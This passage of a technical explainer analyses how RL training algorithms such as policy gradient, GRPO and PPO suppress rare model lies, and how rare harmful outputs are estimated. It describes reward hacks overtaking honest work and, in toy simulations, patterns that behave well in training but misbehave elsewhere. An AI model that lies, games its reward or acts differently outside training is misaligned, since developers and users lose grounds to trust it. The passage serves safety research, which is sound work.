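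Real savings are smaller because a harmful reply can take many forms, and the proposal may produce different forms than the original model does. Angell and colleagues built their proposals by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that made harmful replies more likely. They matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, which would contain only about one harmful reply if the probability were one in 10,000. Their much smaller estimates, including the one-in-eight-million figure above, are therefore largely unchecked.

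In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare harmful replies without a separate proposal distribution. Their method pauses generation at intervals and groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It copies replies in rare, higher-risk groups, discards some from common groups, and adjusts the weights so that the final estimate is still correct on average. In a test with a small story-writing model, about a million direct samples gave an estimated probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for a toxic story. One version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each.

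That doesn't mean 14,336 samples can replace a million. The estimates from individual runs had a standard deviation of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself, and Liu and colleagues report that the method was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Even the estimate from a million direct samples is based on only about 13 toxic stories.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input would make a chosen token the top prediction of tiny models with one, two and four layers. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) also studied this problem. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into more common steps, so a one-in-a-million event could become six steps with a probability of one in ten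 each. Older methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Another older method tended to overestimate, and it did better than the new method when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates.

Several of these methods would improve if researchers could use little compute to generate rare outputs in the forms the model itself would produce. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability using a billion replies sampled from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 prompts. The test covers 21 combinations of a prompt and a behavior, such as swearing or using a Chinese character, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The goal for each method was a sampler that produced the behavior at least 10% of the time and matched the model's real examples of it as closely as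 possible.

None of the methods was both efficient and accurate. Writing special instructions for the model took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 samples and still differed greatly from the real examples. Fine-tuning on real examples eventually worked better, but it caught up only after about a million samples, most of which were used to find the rare examples by ordinary sampling.

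## How long does it take to drive an output's probability down?

Suppose a model lies once in 1,000 replies to a prompt, and its developer wants to reduce that to once in 10,000. With the learning rate and rewards used so far, this takes about 45,000 rollouts on that prompt. The next tenfold reduction takes about 450,000, and the one after that about 4.5 million.

### The elimination time

For small p, the two-output equation gives an average fall in p of 2ηΔp² per rollout. The consequences are easier to see in terms of 1/p, the average number of replies per lie. When p falls by 2ηΔp², 1/p rises by about 2ηΔ, whatever the value of p. The number of replies per lie therefore grows at a steady pace, and going from p₀ to a target ε takes about

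(1/ε − 1/p₀) / (2ηΔ)

rollouts on that prompt. With η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, every five rollouts add one reply per lie.

| Starting probability | Target | Rollouts needed | Lies sampled on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 45,000 | about 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 450,000 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 4.5 million | about 12 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 45 million | about 12 |
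| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 450 million | about 12 |

The formula works best when p is small. From 0.2 to 0.02 it gives 225 rollouts, while the full equation gives 251.

The number of rollouts needed depends much more on the target probability than on the starting one. Reducing an output's probability to one in 10 million takes about 50 million rollouts if it starts at one in 1,000, and about 45 million if it starts at one in a million. Starting with a model that lies 1,000 times less often therefore reduces the number of rollouts by only a tenth.

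A training run of 100 million rollouts, about the size of Reflection AI's, could bring p down to one in 20 million if it used every rollout on the same prompt. Real runs use many prompts. Suppose a tabular policy starts with the same p on every prompt and gets 1,000 rollouts on each of 100,000 prompts. If p starts at 0.2, it falls to about 0.005. If it starts at one in 1,000, it falls to one in 1,200, and if it starts at one in a million, it hardly changes.

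These figures assume one update of size η per rollout. Many algorithms instead average the gradient over a batch. At the same learning rate, the formula then gives the number of updates, so with batches of 1,000 rollouts on the prompt, the case in the first row of the table would take 45 million rollouts. Raising the learning rate along with the batch size can offset this increase, up to a point.

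### Twelve lies for every tenfold cut

Cutting the probability of lying tenfold requires lowering its log-odds by 2.3. Each sampled lie lowers them by about 0.2, so the twelfth lie completes the cut. The number of lies needed is the same at every level of p, but the wait between lies grows as p falls. Starting from one in 1,000, the first lie takes 1,000 rollouts to appear on average, and the twelfth appears about 9,000 rollouts after the eleventh. Starting from one in a million, these waits are one million and about nine million rollouts.

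Over t rollouts, the expected number of sampled lies is about

log(1 + 2ηΔp₀t) / (2ηΔ),

using the natural logarithm. Once t is large, training ten times as long adds only about 12 more lies.

Logarithms like this one are common in the theory of multi-armed bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A single prompt with a fixed set of outputs is a bandit problem. Theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. When each lie reduces the reward by 1, the regret is the number of lies sampled during training.

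*Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that closely matches the formula. For two outputs with rewards between −1 and 1, and a learning rate somewhat below Δ, the expected regret over T rollouts is at most log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) plus a constant. If the policy starts at even odds, η is 0.1 and Δ is just under 1, the bound is about 70 lies in a million rollouts, and the small-step equation predicts 66.

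A bandit theorist would consider 66 mistakes in a million choices a good result. A developer who wants an honest model has more reason to worry, because p is still about one in 200,000 at the end of the run, which means about 5,000 lies in a billion replies to that prompt.

In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that performs well across a whole class of bandit problems. Such an algorithm must keep trying each inferior option, and the number of tries must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of time. If rewards have normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the minimum is about 2 log(T)/Δ² tries per inferior option. At Δ = 1, that is 4.6 lies for every tenfold increase in training time, compared with 11.5 for policy gradient at η = 0.1.

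With a higher learning rate, policy gradient's regret can fall below the Lai–Robbins minimum. In the two-output case, it approaches log(T)/(2Δ), a quarter of that minimum, as the learning rate η approaches Δ. Lattimore (2026) explains in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that this doesn't contradict the Lai–Robbins bound, because choosing such a learning rate requires knowing Δ in advance and the bound doesn't cover algorithms with that knowledge.

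The lower bound comes from noise, since an algorithm has to keep retrying an option with poor results in case those results were bad luck. The example of the honest answer and the lie has no noise. The lie always earns 0, so an algorithm designed for noiseless rewards could discard it after one try. So p declines slowly in that example because of the update rule, not because more samples are statistically necessary.

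### The lie rate that near-optimal reward allows

Most convergence theorems for policy gradient bound the average reward rather than the probability of any particular output. In the two-output case, where the policy lies with probability p and a lie scores Δ less than the truth, the average reward is pΔ below the maximum. A policy whose average reward is s below the maximum therefore lies at a rate of s/Δ. With Δ = 1, a policy within 0.001 of the maximum can lie in up to one of every 1,000 replies. If the scoring rule barely distinguishes the lie from the truth, so that Δ = 0.01, a policy equally close to the maximum can lie in up to one of every ten.

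With that conversion, the theorems say something about lies. Mei and colleagues studied exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, they prove that the shortfall after t updates is at most

5/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best output reaches during training. If the policy starts with K equally probable outputs, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. If it starts out honest 99.9% of the time, c is 0.999 and the bound is close to 5/t.

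They also prove that nothing faster than 1/t is possible. For any learning rate up to 1 and large enough t, the shortfall is at least

Δ²/(6t).

This lower bound applies to a bad output whose probability is falling. With Δ = 1, p is eventually at least 1/(6t). The small-step equation gives 1/(2t) at a learning rate of 1, which is three times as large. Reaching one in a million would therefore take at least about 170,000 updates according to the bound, and about 500,000 according to the equation. The theorem already assumes exact gradients, so larger batches cannot make p fall faster than the bound allows at these learning rates.

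The constant c, by contrast, matters when the best output is rare. If its probability drops to 0.001 at some point, the upper bound becomes a million times weaker than it would be at c = 1.

### When the good output is the rare one

The two-output equation is symmetric between the honest answer and the lie. At η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, reducing a lie from even odds to one in 1,000 takes about 5,060 rollouts, and so does raising an honest answer from one in 1,000 to even odds. But the policy samples about 40 lies in the first case and about 5,020 in the second. Policy gradient is slow in both cases because one output is rare, but the policy performs badly during training only in the second case.

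Mei and colleagues give an example with three outputs that earn rewards of 5, 4 and 4. Suppose the best output has a probability of two in a million and the other two share the rest almost equally. The policy's average reward is then almost 1 below the maximum, which is nearly as bad as this problem allows, yet the gradient's length is only about 2.4 millionths. The gradient is this small because the two common outputs earn almost exactly the average reward, so their advantages are close to zero, while the best output has a large advantage but almost no probability.

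They use this example to show that the dependence on the best output's probability is unavoidable. When a good answer is rare, unlike when a lie is rare, the model may still have a lot of reward to gain, so a developer can't treat a small gradient as evidence that training is finished.

The best output can also become rare during training. In the slow run of the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the best output's probability drops before it recovers. Mei and colleagues show that this probability reaches its lowest point no later than when the best output becomes four times as probable as the worst. This ratio is larger when the best two rewards are closer together.

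Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, build a much more severe case. They consider a Markov decision process, in which a policy moves through a series of states and chooses an action in each. Their process has at most three actions per state. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions, training starts equally often from every state, and the gradients are exact. Even so, getting within 0.07 of the best average value takes at least a number of updates proportional to

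S^(2^(b/(1 − γ))) / η,

where S is the number of states, b is a fixed constant, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the policy has to plan.

The delay arises because, in each of the main states, the best action has a positive advantage only once the policy acts well further along the chain. Until then, its advantage is negative and training lowers its probability. By the time the policy acts well in the later states, the action is very rare and its probability takes a long time to recover. If one state needs T updates, the state two places later needs at least roughly T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state needs 1,000 updates, every second state after it needs at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion, respectively.

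The result concerns a good output that has become rare, so it doesn't mean that suppressing a rare lie takes exponential time. It also describes a worst case that Li and colleagues constructed. It could matter if honesty depended on a sequence of steps that earned reward only when taken together, but not for a policy that already answers honestly nearly all the time.

### What changes with sampled gradients

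Exact gradients leave out the randomness of sampling. Until recently, theorists could handle sampled gradients only by shrinking the learning rate during training or controlling the noise in some other way. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove that a small constant learning rate is enough. The policy converges to the best output with probability 1, and the expected shortfall after t rollouts is at most a constant divided by t.

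Their proof depends on a property of softmax that also explains why rare lies persist. As a policy concentrates on one output, the average size of its sampled updates shrinks along with the exact gradient, so the noise dies down on its own. The same property prevents any output's probability from falling faster than about 1/t, so the policy keeps sampling every output infinitely often. This guarantee of exploration is useful in bandit theory because the policy will retry outputs that look bad, but it also means that a lie a developer is trying to eliminate will come back.

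In the same paper, Mei, Zhong and colleagues also describe a problem in which the best output starts out rare. The policy's expected reward falls short of the best reward by at least 90% of the gap between the best two rewards, for a time inversely proportional to the best output's starting probability. They saw these plateaus in simulations with ten outputs when the best one started at a probability of 0.02 or 0.03. When all outputs started equally likely, the shortfall shrank at close to the predicted 1/t rate over two million steps.

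*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate, as long as no two outputs have exactly the same average reward. The argument starts from the fact that an output sampled only finitely often keeps a finite logit. If the policy eventually sampled only one output, every logit would stay finite, so every probability would stay above some positive value. The policy would then have to sample the other outputs again, which means it can't sample only one output forever. The probabilities of bad outputs still go to zero, even though the policy samples some of them infinitely often.

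That theorem covers both bad outputs fading and good outputs recovering, but it doesn't limit how long either takes. Baudry and colleagues show how long recovery can take when the learning rate η is too high. In their example with two outputs, the better one earns either 1 or −1, averaging Δ, and the other always earns 0. If the better output earns −1 several times early on, large updates can make it so rare that the policy never samples it again during the run. With Δ = 0.1, this becomes a serious problem when η is above about 0.1. At η = 0.2, regret grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of training time, which is much faster than logarithmically.

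This limits how much a developer can speed up elimination by raising the learning rate. Raising it tenfold cuts the time in the first table by a factor of ten, but noisy rewards can then make the policy stop producing a good answer by chance. That danger is absent in the noise-free example, where honest answers get a reward of 1 and lies get 0.

With more than two outputs, the safe learning rate is lower still. Baudry and colleagues show that it has to shrink in proportion to the number of outputs to avoid such failures on every problem. Lattimore, analyzing a continuous-time approximation, finds a different obstacle when two outputs are almost equally good and many others are much worse. As the bad outputs lose probability, the top two gain it, but which one gains faster is random. If the slightly worse one gains faster, the best output can be very rare by the time the bad ones have almost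 disappeared. Avoiding this requires a learning rate of order Δ², where Δ is the gap between the top two.

Lattimore also proves a limit on how far any logit can fall. If all logits start at 0 and the run lasts n rollouts, the chance that a given logit ever drops below −log(n/δ) is at most δ. For a million rollouts and δ = 0.01, the limit is −18.4. In the two-output example, the lie's logit would be about −6.1 by then, so the limit is loose.

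*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends these results to ordinary training with separate updates. Regret grows logarithmically if the learning rate is small enough, but the theorem requires a very small one, about 0.0004 for 1,000 outputs, gaps of 1 and a million rollouts. Lattimore also reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in the 2023 proof of logarithmic regret. The corrected argument probably shows regret growing as a power of the logarithm, which is still slow.

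Jia and Ouyang (2026) relax the condition in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proving logarithmic regret for learning rates up to a limit inversely proportional to the number of outputs. With 1,000 outputs, gaps of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the limit in their continuous-time version is 0.002. Their explicit bound confirms that regret is logarithmic for a fixed set of outputs, but it includes a term that more than doubles with each additional output. Language models can produce too many different replies for the bound to give a practical guarantee.

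### How starting probabilities shape a run

Whether an output survives depends on its probability as well as its reward. Geodesic uses toy models to study a case where two outputs earn the same reward and a third earns less. The two better outputs have equal advantages, but the more probable one gets a larger expected update. The ratio of its probability to the other's therefore keeps growing as long as the third output has any probability.

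The ratio between the two good outputs grows more slowly as the bad output becomes rarer. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 when the bad output's probability is one in 100. With exact gradients and small steps, the ratio is about 2.3 when that probability reaches one in 1,000 and about 4.8 at one in 10,000. Each tenfold drop in probability takes roughly ten times as long as the one before.

Sampling makes this process partly random. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with the two good outputs equally probable ended up favoring different ones, depending on which the policy happened to sample early. Small batches and high learning rates made the results vary more.

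Geodesic also applies the model to internal patterns that receive the same reward in training. One pattern completes tasks both in training and elsewhere, while another completes them in training but misbehaves elsewhere. Three simulated runs with different starting mixtures of these patterns looked identical during training. Only the run that started with more of the well-behaved pattern behaved well outside training. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models work this way.

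The elimination formula can also be run in reverse to estimate how long a rare output takes to overtake a common one that earns less. In the earlier model, a reward hack earns 1 and honest work earns 0.8. If the hack starts at a probability of one in 1,000, with Δ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, it takes about 25,000 rollouts to reach 50%, and its probability stays below 1% for the first 22,500. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 25 million rollouts. The delay is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability. A developer tracking the hack's frequency would see very little of it until shortly before it became the more common output.

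### Floors from entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Trainers often add an entropy bonus of weight τ to the reward, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over many outputs. Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, this bonus makes convergence exponential instead of 1/t. But the policy converges to a different distribution than it would without the bonus, with each output's probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward.

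In the two-output case, the odds of a lie at that point are

e^(−Δ/τ).

With τ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, this is e^(−10), or about one lie in 22,000 replies. More training doesn't lower it.

With the entropy bonus, the policy gets close to its optimum sooner mainly because the optimum is nearer. At any p below 0.5, the bonus weakens the push against the lie, because making the lie rarer reduces entropy. When p is one in 1,000, only 31% of the push remains. Exponential convergence can also be slow, because its rate depends on the probability of the rarest output. Near the floor of one in 22,000, the remaining distance in log-odds takes about 760,000 rollouts to halve.

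If a lie's probability starts below the floor, the bonus raises it. A lie at one in a million would slowly become more common until it reached one in 22,000. But the bonus helps when the good output is the rare one. If an honest answer has a probability of one in a million, the bonus makes the push toward honesty about 2.4 times as strong.

The floor also depends on how many ways there are to lie. An entropy bonus gives every reply with the same reward the same final probability. If there were 1,000 false replies for each true one, the odds of lying would be 1,000 times higher, and the policy would lie about 4% of the time.

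Mei and colleagues suggest either removing the bonus after the early part of training or gradually reducing its weight. After removal, the guarantee returns to the 1/t rate, but the policy no longer starts from a point where the best output is rare. They have only partial results for a gradually shrinking bonus.

A KL penalty of weight β charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The algebra is the same as for the entropy bonus, with β times the log of the reference probability added to each reward. The final odds of a lie are the reference model's odds multiplied by

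e^(−Δ/β).

With β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, training can cut the odds by a factor of about 22,000 and no further.

| Lie rate of the reference model | Floor with an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 | Floor with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22 billion |

For a lie that starts at a probability of one in a million, the KL floor hardly matters, because getting near it would take more than 100 billion rollouts on the prompt. The KL penalty does slow the decline a little, because its pull toward the reference model grows as the policy moves away. The first tenfold drop takes about 54 million rollouts with the penalty and 45 million without it.

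The KL floor becomes important when lying lowers the reward only slightly. If Δ and β are both 0.1, training can reduce the odds of lying by at most a factor of 2.7. A reference model that lies in 20% of its replies would still lie in about 8% of them, however long training continued.

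## Do other training algorithms keep the push from shrinking?

Some training algorithms remove the factor of p from the expected update. Under natural policy gradient, a lie's odds shrink by the same proportion at every update. At η = 0.1, going from one lie in 1,000 replies to one in 10,000 takes about 23 updates, and so does every later tenfold cut. Ordinary policy gradient takes about 45,000 updates for the first cut and ten times as many for the next. But the figure of 23 is for a trainer that knows the reward of every output, including those the policy didn't produce.

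### Taking the probability out of the update

Ordinary policy gradient changes an output's logit by η × π(a) × A(a) on average. Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary game theory in which strategies spread if they do better than the population average. Written in terms of logits, it gives

change in z(a) = η × A(a),

without the factor π(a). Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, identify that factor as the reason softmax policy gradient adapts slowly. In the two-output example, the lie's logit now falls by η(1 − p)Δ and the honest answer's rises by ηpΔ. The log-odds of lying therefore fall by ηΔ per update, whatever p is, and after t updates the odds are

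(odds at the start) × e^(−ηΔt).

Natural policy gradient gives the same rule through a different derivation. The ordinary gradient is the direction that raises reward fastest for a parameter change of a given length. For the natural gradient, the length of a step is how much it changes the policy's output distribution. Changing the logit of a one-in-a-million output barely changes that distribution, so the natural gradient moves that logit much further than the ordinary gradient does. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, and for a tabular softmax policy this multiplication cancels π(a).

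Natural policy gradient also cancels the effect that the probability of reaching a decision has on the size of the update, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out. In the earlier example of a lie that follows a rare opening phrase, the lie's logit fell by only 0.000025 per update, whereas natural policy gradient would lower it by 0.05.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the shortfall in average reward shrinks exponentially when gradients are exact. In the running example, if the policy starts out honest 80% of the time, the paper's bound guarantees that each update cuts the shortfall by at least 7.8%.

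Hennes and colleagues focused mainly on good options that had become rare. In one test, a player had to match an opponent's coin, which showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The player learned the reward of every option in each round. Softmax policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With a third option that always lost, its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, the discrete-time version of replicator dynamics, kept its regret nearly constant in both cases. By the time the opponent switched, softmax policy gradient had made tails so rare that the logit for tails rose slowly. In the three-option version, the losing option's logit was also barely falling.

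"Neural Replicator Dynamics" turns replicator dynamics into a training algorithm for neural networks, NeuRD, by changing one line of the standard policy-gradient update. NeuRD learned faster than softmax policy gradient in two simplified forms of poker and a bidding game. Because its logits can grow without limit, the paper also blocks updates that would take a logit outside a fixed range, which keeps each action's probability p above a minimum.

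### Estimating the advantages from samples

In those games a player has only a few options, so a critic can learn to predict the value of each one. A language model has far too many possible replies, and a critic trained on its rollouts would have to extrapolate to estimate the reward of a lie that never appeared in them. The alternative is to use only the reward of the sampled output and divide it by that output's probability, to make up for how rarely it is sampled.

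The table compares this with ordinary policy gradient for a lie that has a one-in-a-million probability. Both columns use the policy's average reward as the baseline.

| Rollout | Fall in log-odds, ordinary policy gradient | Fall in log-odds, natural policy gradient from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| Honest answer | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Average | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |

The average push is now as strong as it would be for a common lie, but almost all of it comes from the one rollout in a million that contains the lie. In 37% of million-rollout runs, the lie never appears, and its log-odds fall by only 0.1 over the whole run.

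If the lie does appear, a single penalty lowers its probability below what a computer can represent. Updates this large work well only if the scoring is never wrong. If a reward model mistakenly gives that one lie a score of 1.1 when the average is 1, the lie's logit rises by 10,000, and the policy lies every time from then on.

Ordinary policy gradient avoids such steps because its gradient contains a factor π(a) that cancels the division, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. As a compromise, they propose dividing by π(a) plus a constant, or by 1 if that sum exceeds 1. A constant of 0.01 keeps the multiplier from exceeding 100. But the expected push on a one-in-a-million lie is then only about 100 times the ordinary one, and it again shrinks in proportion to p. In tests on two simple control tasks,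 they got roughly their best results with the constant at 1, which removes the division.

Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient estimated from samples can settle permanently on an inferior output even when rewards are noise-free. They assume positive rewards and no baseline, so every sampled output gains probability. If the policy happens to sample the same output many times in a row, the probability of everything else falls exponentially, fast enough that there is a real chance the policy never samples anything else again. Ordinary policy gradient can't get permanently stuck this way, because it keeps sampling every output.

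This result generalises to a trade-off. Under some technical conditions, an on-policy algorithm can't both converge faster than 1/t and be guaranteed to reach the best output. Rare lies therefore decline slowly partly because the algorithm remains able to recover from unlucky samples.

The exception is when the trainer knows a number between the best reward and the second best. With that number as the baseline, natural policy gradient converges exponentially and with probability 1. In the running example, a baseline of 0.5 makes every honest rollout lower the log-odds of lying by 0.05, so the probability of lying approaches zero even if training never samples a lie. If a checker returns only 1 or 0, the trainer already knows such a number, because any value between 0 and 1 works.

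However, the theorem assumes a single best output, while a question usually has many acceptable answers. An update on an honest rollout lowers the probability of every other reply, including the other good ones, by the same proportion. The updates would also be enormous, because they divide by the probability of the sampled reply, and any particular long reply is rare. For example, a reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

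### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

GRPO applies a milder correction. It draws G rollouts for a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one rollout is a lie with a reward of 0 and the rest are honest answers with a reward of 1. The average is (G − 1)/G, so the lie is (G − 1)/G below it. The standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other gives

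advantage of the lie = −√(G − 1).

For G = 16 this is about −3.9, and each honest answer gets about +0.26. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the lie's advantage would be about −0.94. The division makes the penalty about four times as strong in groups of 16 and eight times as strong in groups of 64. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula, in which each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(k/(N − k)) if k of N answers are correct.

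*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's update, averaged over the group, equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. In the two-output example, a GRPO update on a group with standard deviation σ therefore lowers the log-odds of lying by 2ησ, while a Dr. GRPO update lowers them by 2ησ².

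As groups get very large, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). The push on a one-in-a-million lie would then be 1/400 of the push at p = 0.2, compared with 1/160,000 for ordinary policy gradient. Most of that improvement disappears in groups of practical size.

| Probability of lying, p | Groups of 16 with equal rewards | Expected fall in log-odds per group, without division | With division (GRPO) | GRPO with very large groups |
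|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| 0.02 | 72% | 0.0037 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 0.00019 | 0.00077 | 0.0063 |
| 0.000001 | 99.998% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00020 |

When lies are rare, a group contains one with probability about Gp, and the expected fall in log-odds is about 2ηp√(G − 1). This is still proportional to p, but about √G times as large as it would be without the division. With groups of 16 and one update per group, going from one lie in 1,000 replies to one in 10,000 takes about 11,600 updates instead of 48,000. The next tenfold cut takes about 116,000.

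Larger groups help only if they are large enough to contain several lies. According to Bay and Yearick, getting within 5% of the large-group push takes at least 2.5/(p(1 − p)) rollouts per group, where p is the probability of the lie. A one-in-a-million lie would therefore need at least 2.5 million rollouts of a single prompt, and they note that the formula underestimates the number needed at extreme probabilities.

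### Groups with equal rewards

Under GRPO, a group of samples that all get the same reward doesn't change the policy, except through a KL penalty if there is one. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this is still true with clipping. If rewards are 0 or 1 and each sample has probability p of getting a 1, a group of G samples has equal rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Where Groups Split* (2026) shows that this formula holds whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

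Groups with equal rewards are common in practice. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run in which this was true of 69% of 800 groups, mostly because every answer was wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate from a small Llama model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. In their simulated training run, that share rose toward 100% as the policy learned to solve its prompts. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens.

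For a mostly honest policy, nearly all of these groups contain only honest answers. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards them and draws new groups until it has enough with mixed rewards. This reduces the number of updates needed, but not the number of rollouts. If the policy lies once in a million answers, about one group of 16 in 62,500 contains a lie. Each such group lowers the log-odds of lying by 0.048, so cutting p tenfold takes about 48 of them at any p, but each successive tenfold cut takes ten times as many rollouts as the one before.

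*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies, such as shifting effort between tasks or computing nonzero advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. Another approach scores every answer against a fixed number instead of the group's average, so a group of honest answers still produces an update. In a tabular policy, this does little to suppress a rare lie. An honest rollout with an advantage of 1 lowers the log-odds of lying by 2ηp, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ when the probability of lying, p, is one in a million. The approach also provides no basis for distinguishing an unsampled lie from an unsampled good answer, since neither has been scored.

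### Why a larger penalty can have no effect

Raising the penalty for lying doesn't help under GRPO if the lie is the only reason that rewards in the group differ. Suppose the lie gets −999 instead of 0, which makes the reward gap 1,000 times larger. The lie's distance from the average grows by a factor of 1,000, but so does the standard deviation, and the advantage is still −√(G − 1). (Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation, which matters only when the reward gap is also very small.)

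When honest answers also differ in reward, a larger penalty makes the lie's advantage more negative, but only to a limit. Suppose the 15 honest answers in a group of 16 have an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the lie scores 1 below that average, its advantage is about −1.7. If it scores 10 below, its advantage is about −3.8, and no penalty can push it below −3.9. Raising the penalty also weakens the training signal for everything else in the groups where the lie appears. In this example, the larger penalty shrinks the differences in advantage among the honest answers to less than a quarter of what they were.

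Dr. GRPO does respond to larger penalties, because it doesn't divide.

### How PPO's clipping limits one batch

PPO often makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, and most versions of GRPO use its method for keeping those updates from changing the policy too much. For each sampled token, the method computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the batch. If the token has a negative advantage and the ratio drops below 1 − ε, where ε is typically 0.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient.

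One batch can therefore lower a penalised token's probability by about 20% before clipping removes the token's own penalty. A token at one in a million would drop to about 0.8 in a million, and a tenfold cut would take at least 11 batches that contain it. The drop can exceed this limit because the first update always starts from a ratio of 1, where clipping can't block it, and a large enough step can overshoot. Updates from other tokens can also lower the probability further.

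The limit applies to each token separately, so a lie that depends on a single improbable token can lose about 20% of its probability per batch. If the lie's improbability is spread over 20 tokens and each token becomes 20% less likely, the lie loses almost 99% of its probability.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this rule is too strict for rare tokens and too lax for common ones. A drop in a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 stays within the limit, while a drop from 1 in a million to 0.7 in a million exceeds it. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, most of the tokens that hit the limit had probabilities below 0.15.

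They then removed the limit for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing only the lower limit, which restricts how far an update can reduce a penalised token's probability, made early learning much faster, but performance later fell as the policy's outputs became too uniform. Removing both limits worked best. They propose limiting the absolute change in probability instead, which would in effect exempt a one-in-a-million token from clipping. A penalty could then have a larger effect on the rare occasions when the lie appears.

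Yang and colleagues found that improbable tokens dominate the gradient, but *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that this can reverse when a trainer makes more updates from each batch, because the ratios of rare tokens vary more and clipping removes more of those tokens. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) deliberately leaves the most surprising tokens out of the update. If the token that starts a rare lie is among them, training never penalises that token, even when the policy samples it.

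### Different functions of the success rate

Each of these choices amounts to maximising a different function of the success rate t, which is 1 − p in the running example. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that REINFORCE with 0-or-1 rewards maximises t itself. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers in each group, approximately maximises log t. GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √t, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds of success.

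The slope of each function at t determines how strong the push is. The table shows the expected fall in the log-odds of lying per group when p is small.

| Method | Function of t | Very large groups | Groups of G, most without a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | t | 2ηp | 2ηp |
| Rejection sampling | log t | 2ηp | 2ηp |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √t | 2η√p | 2ηp√(G − 1) |
| Division by the variance | log(t/(1 − t)) | 2η | 2ηpG |

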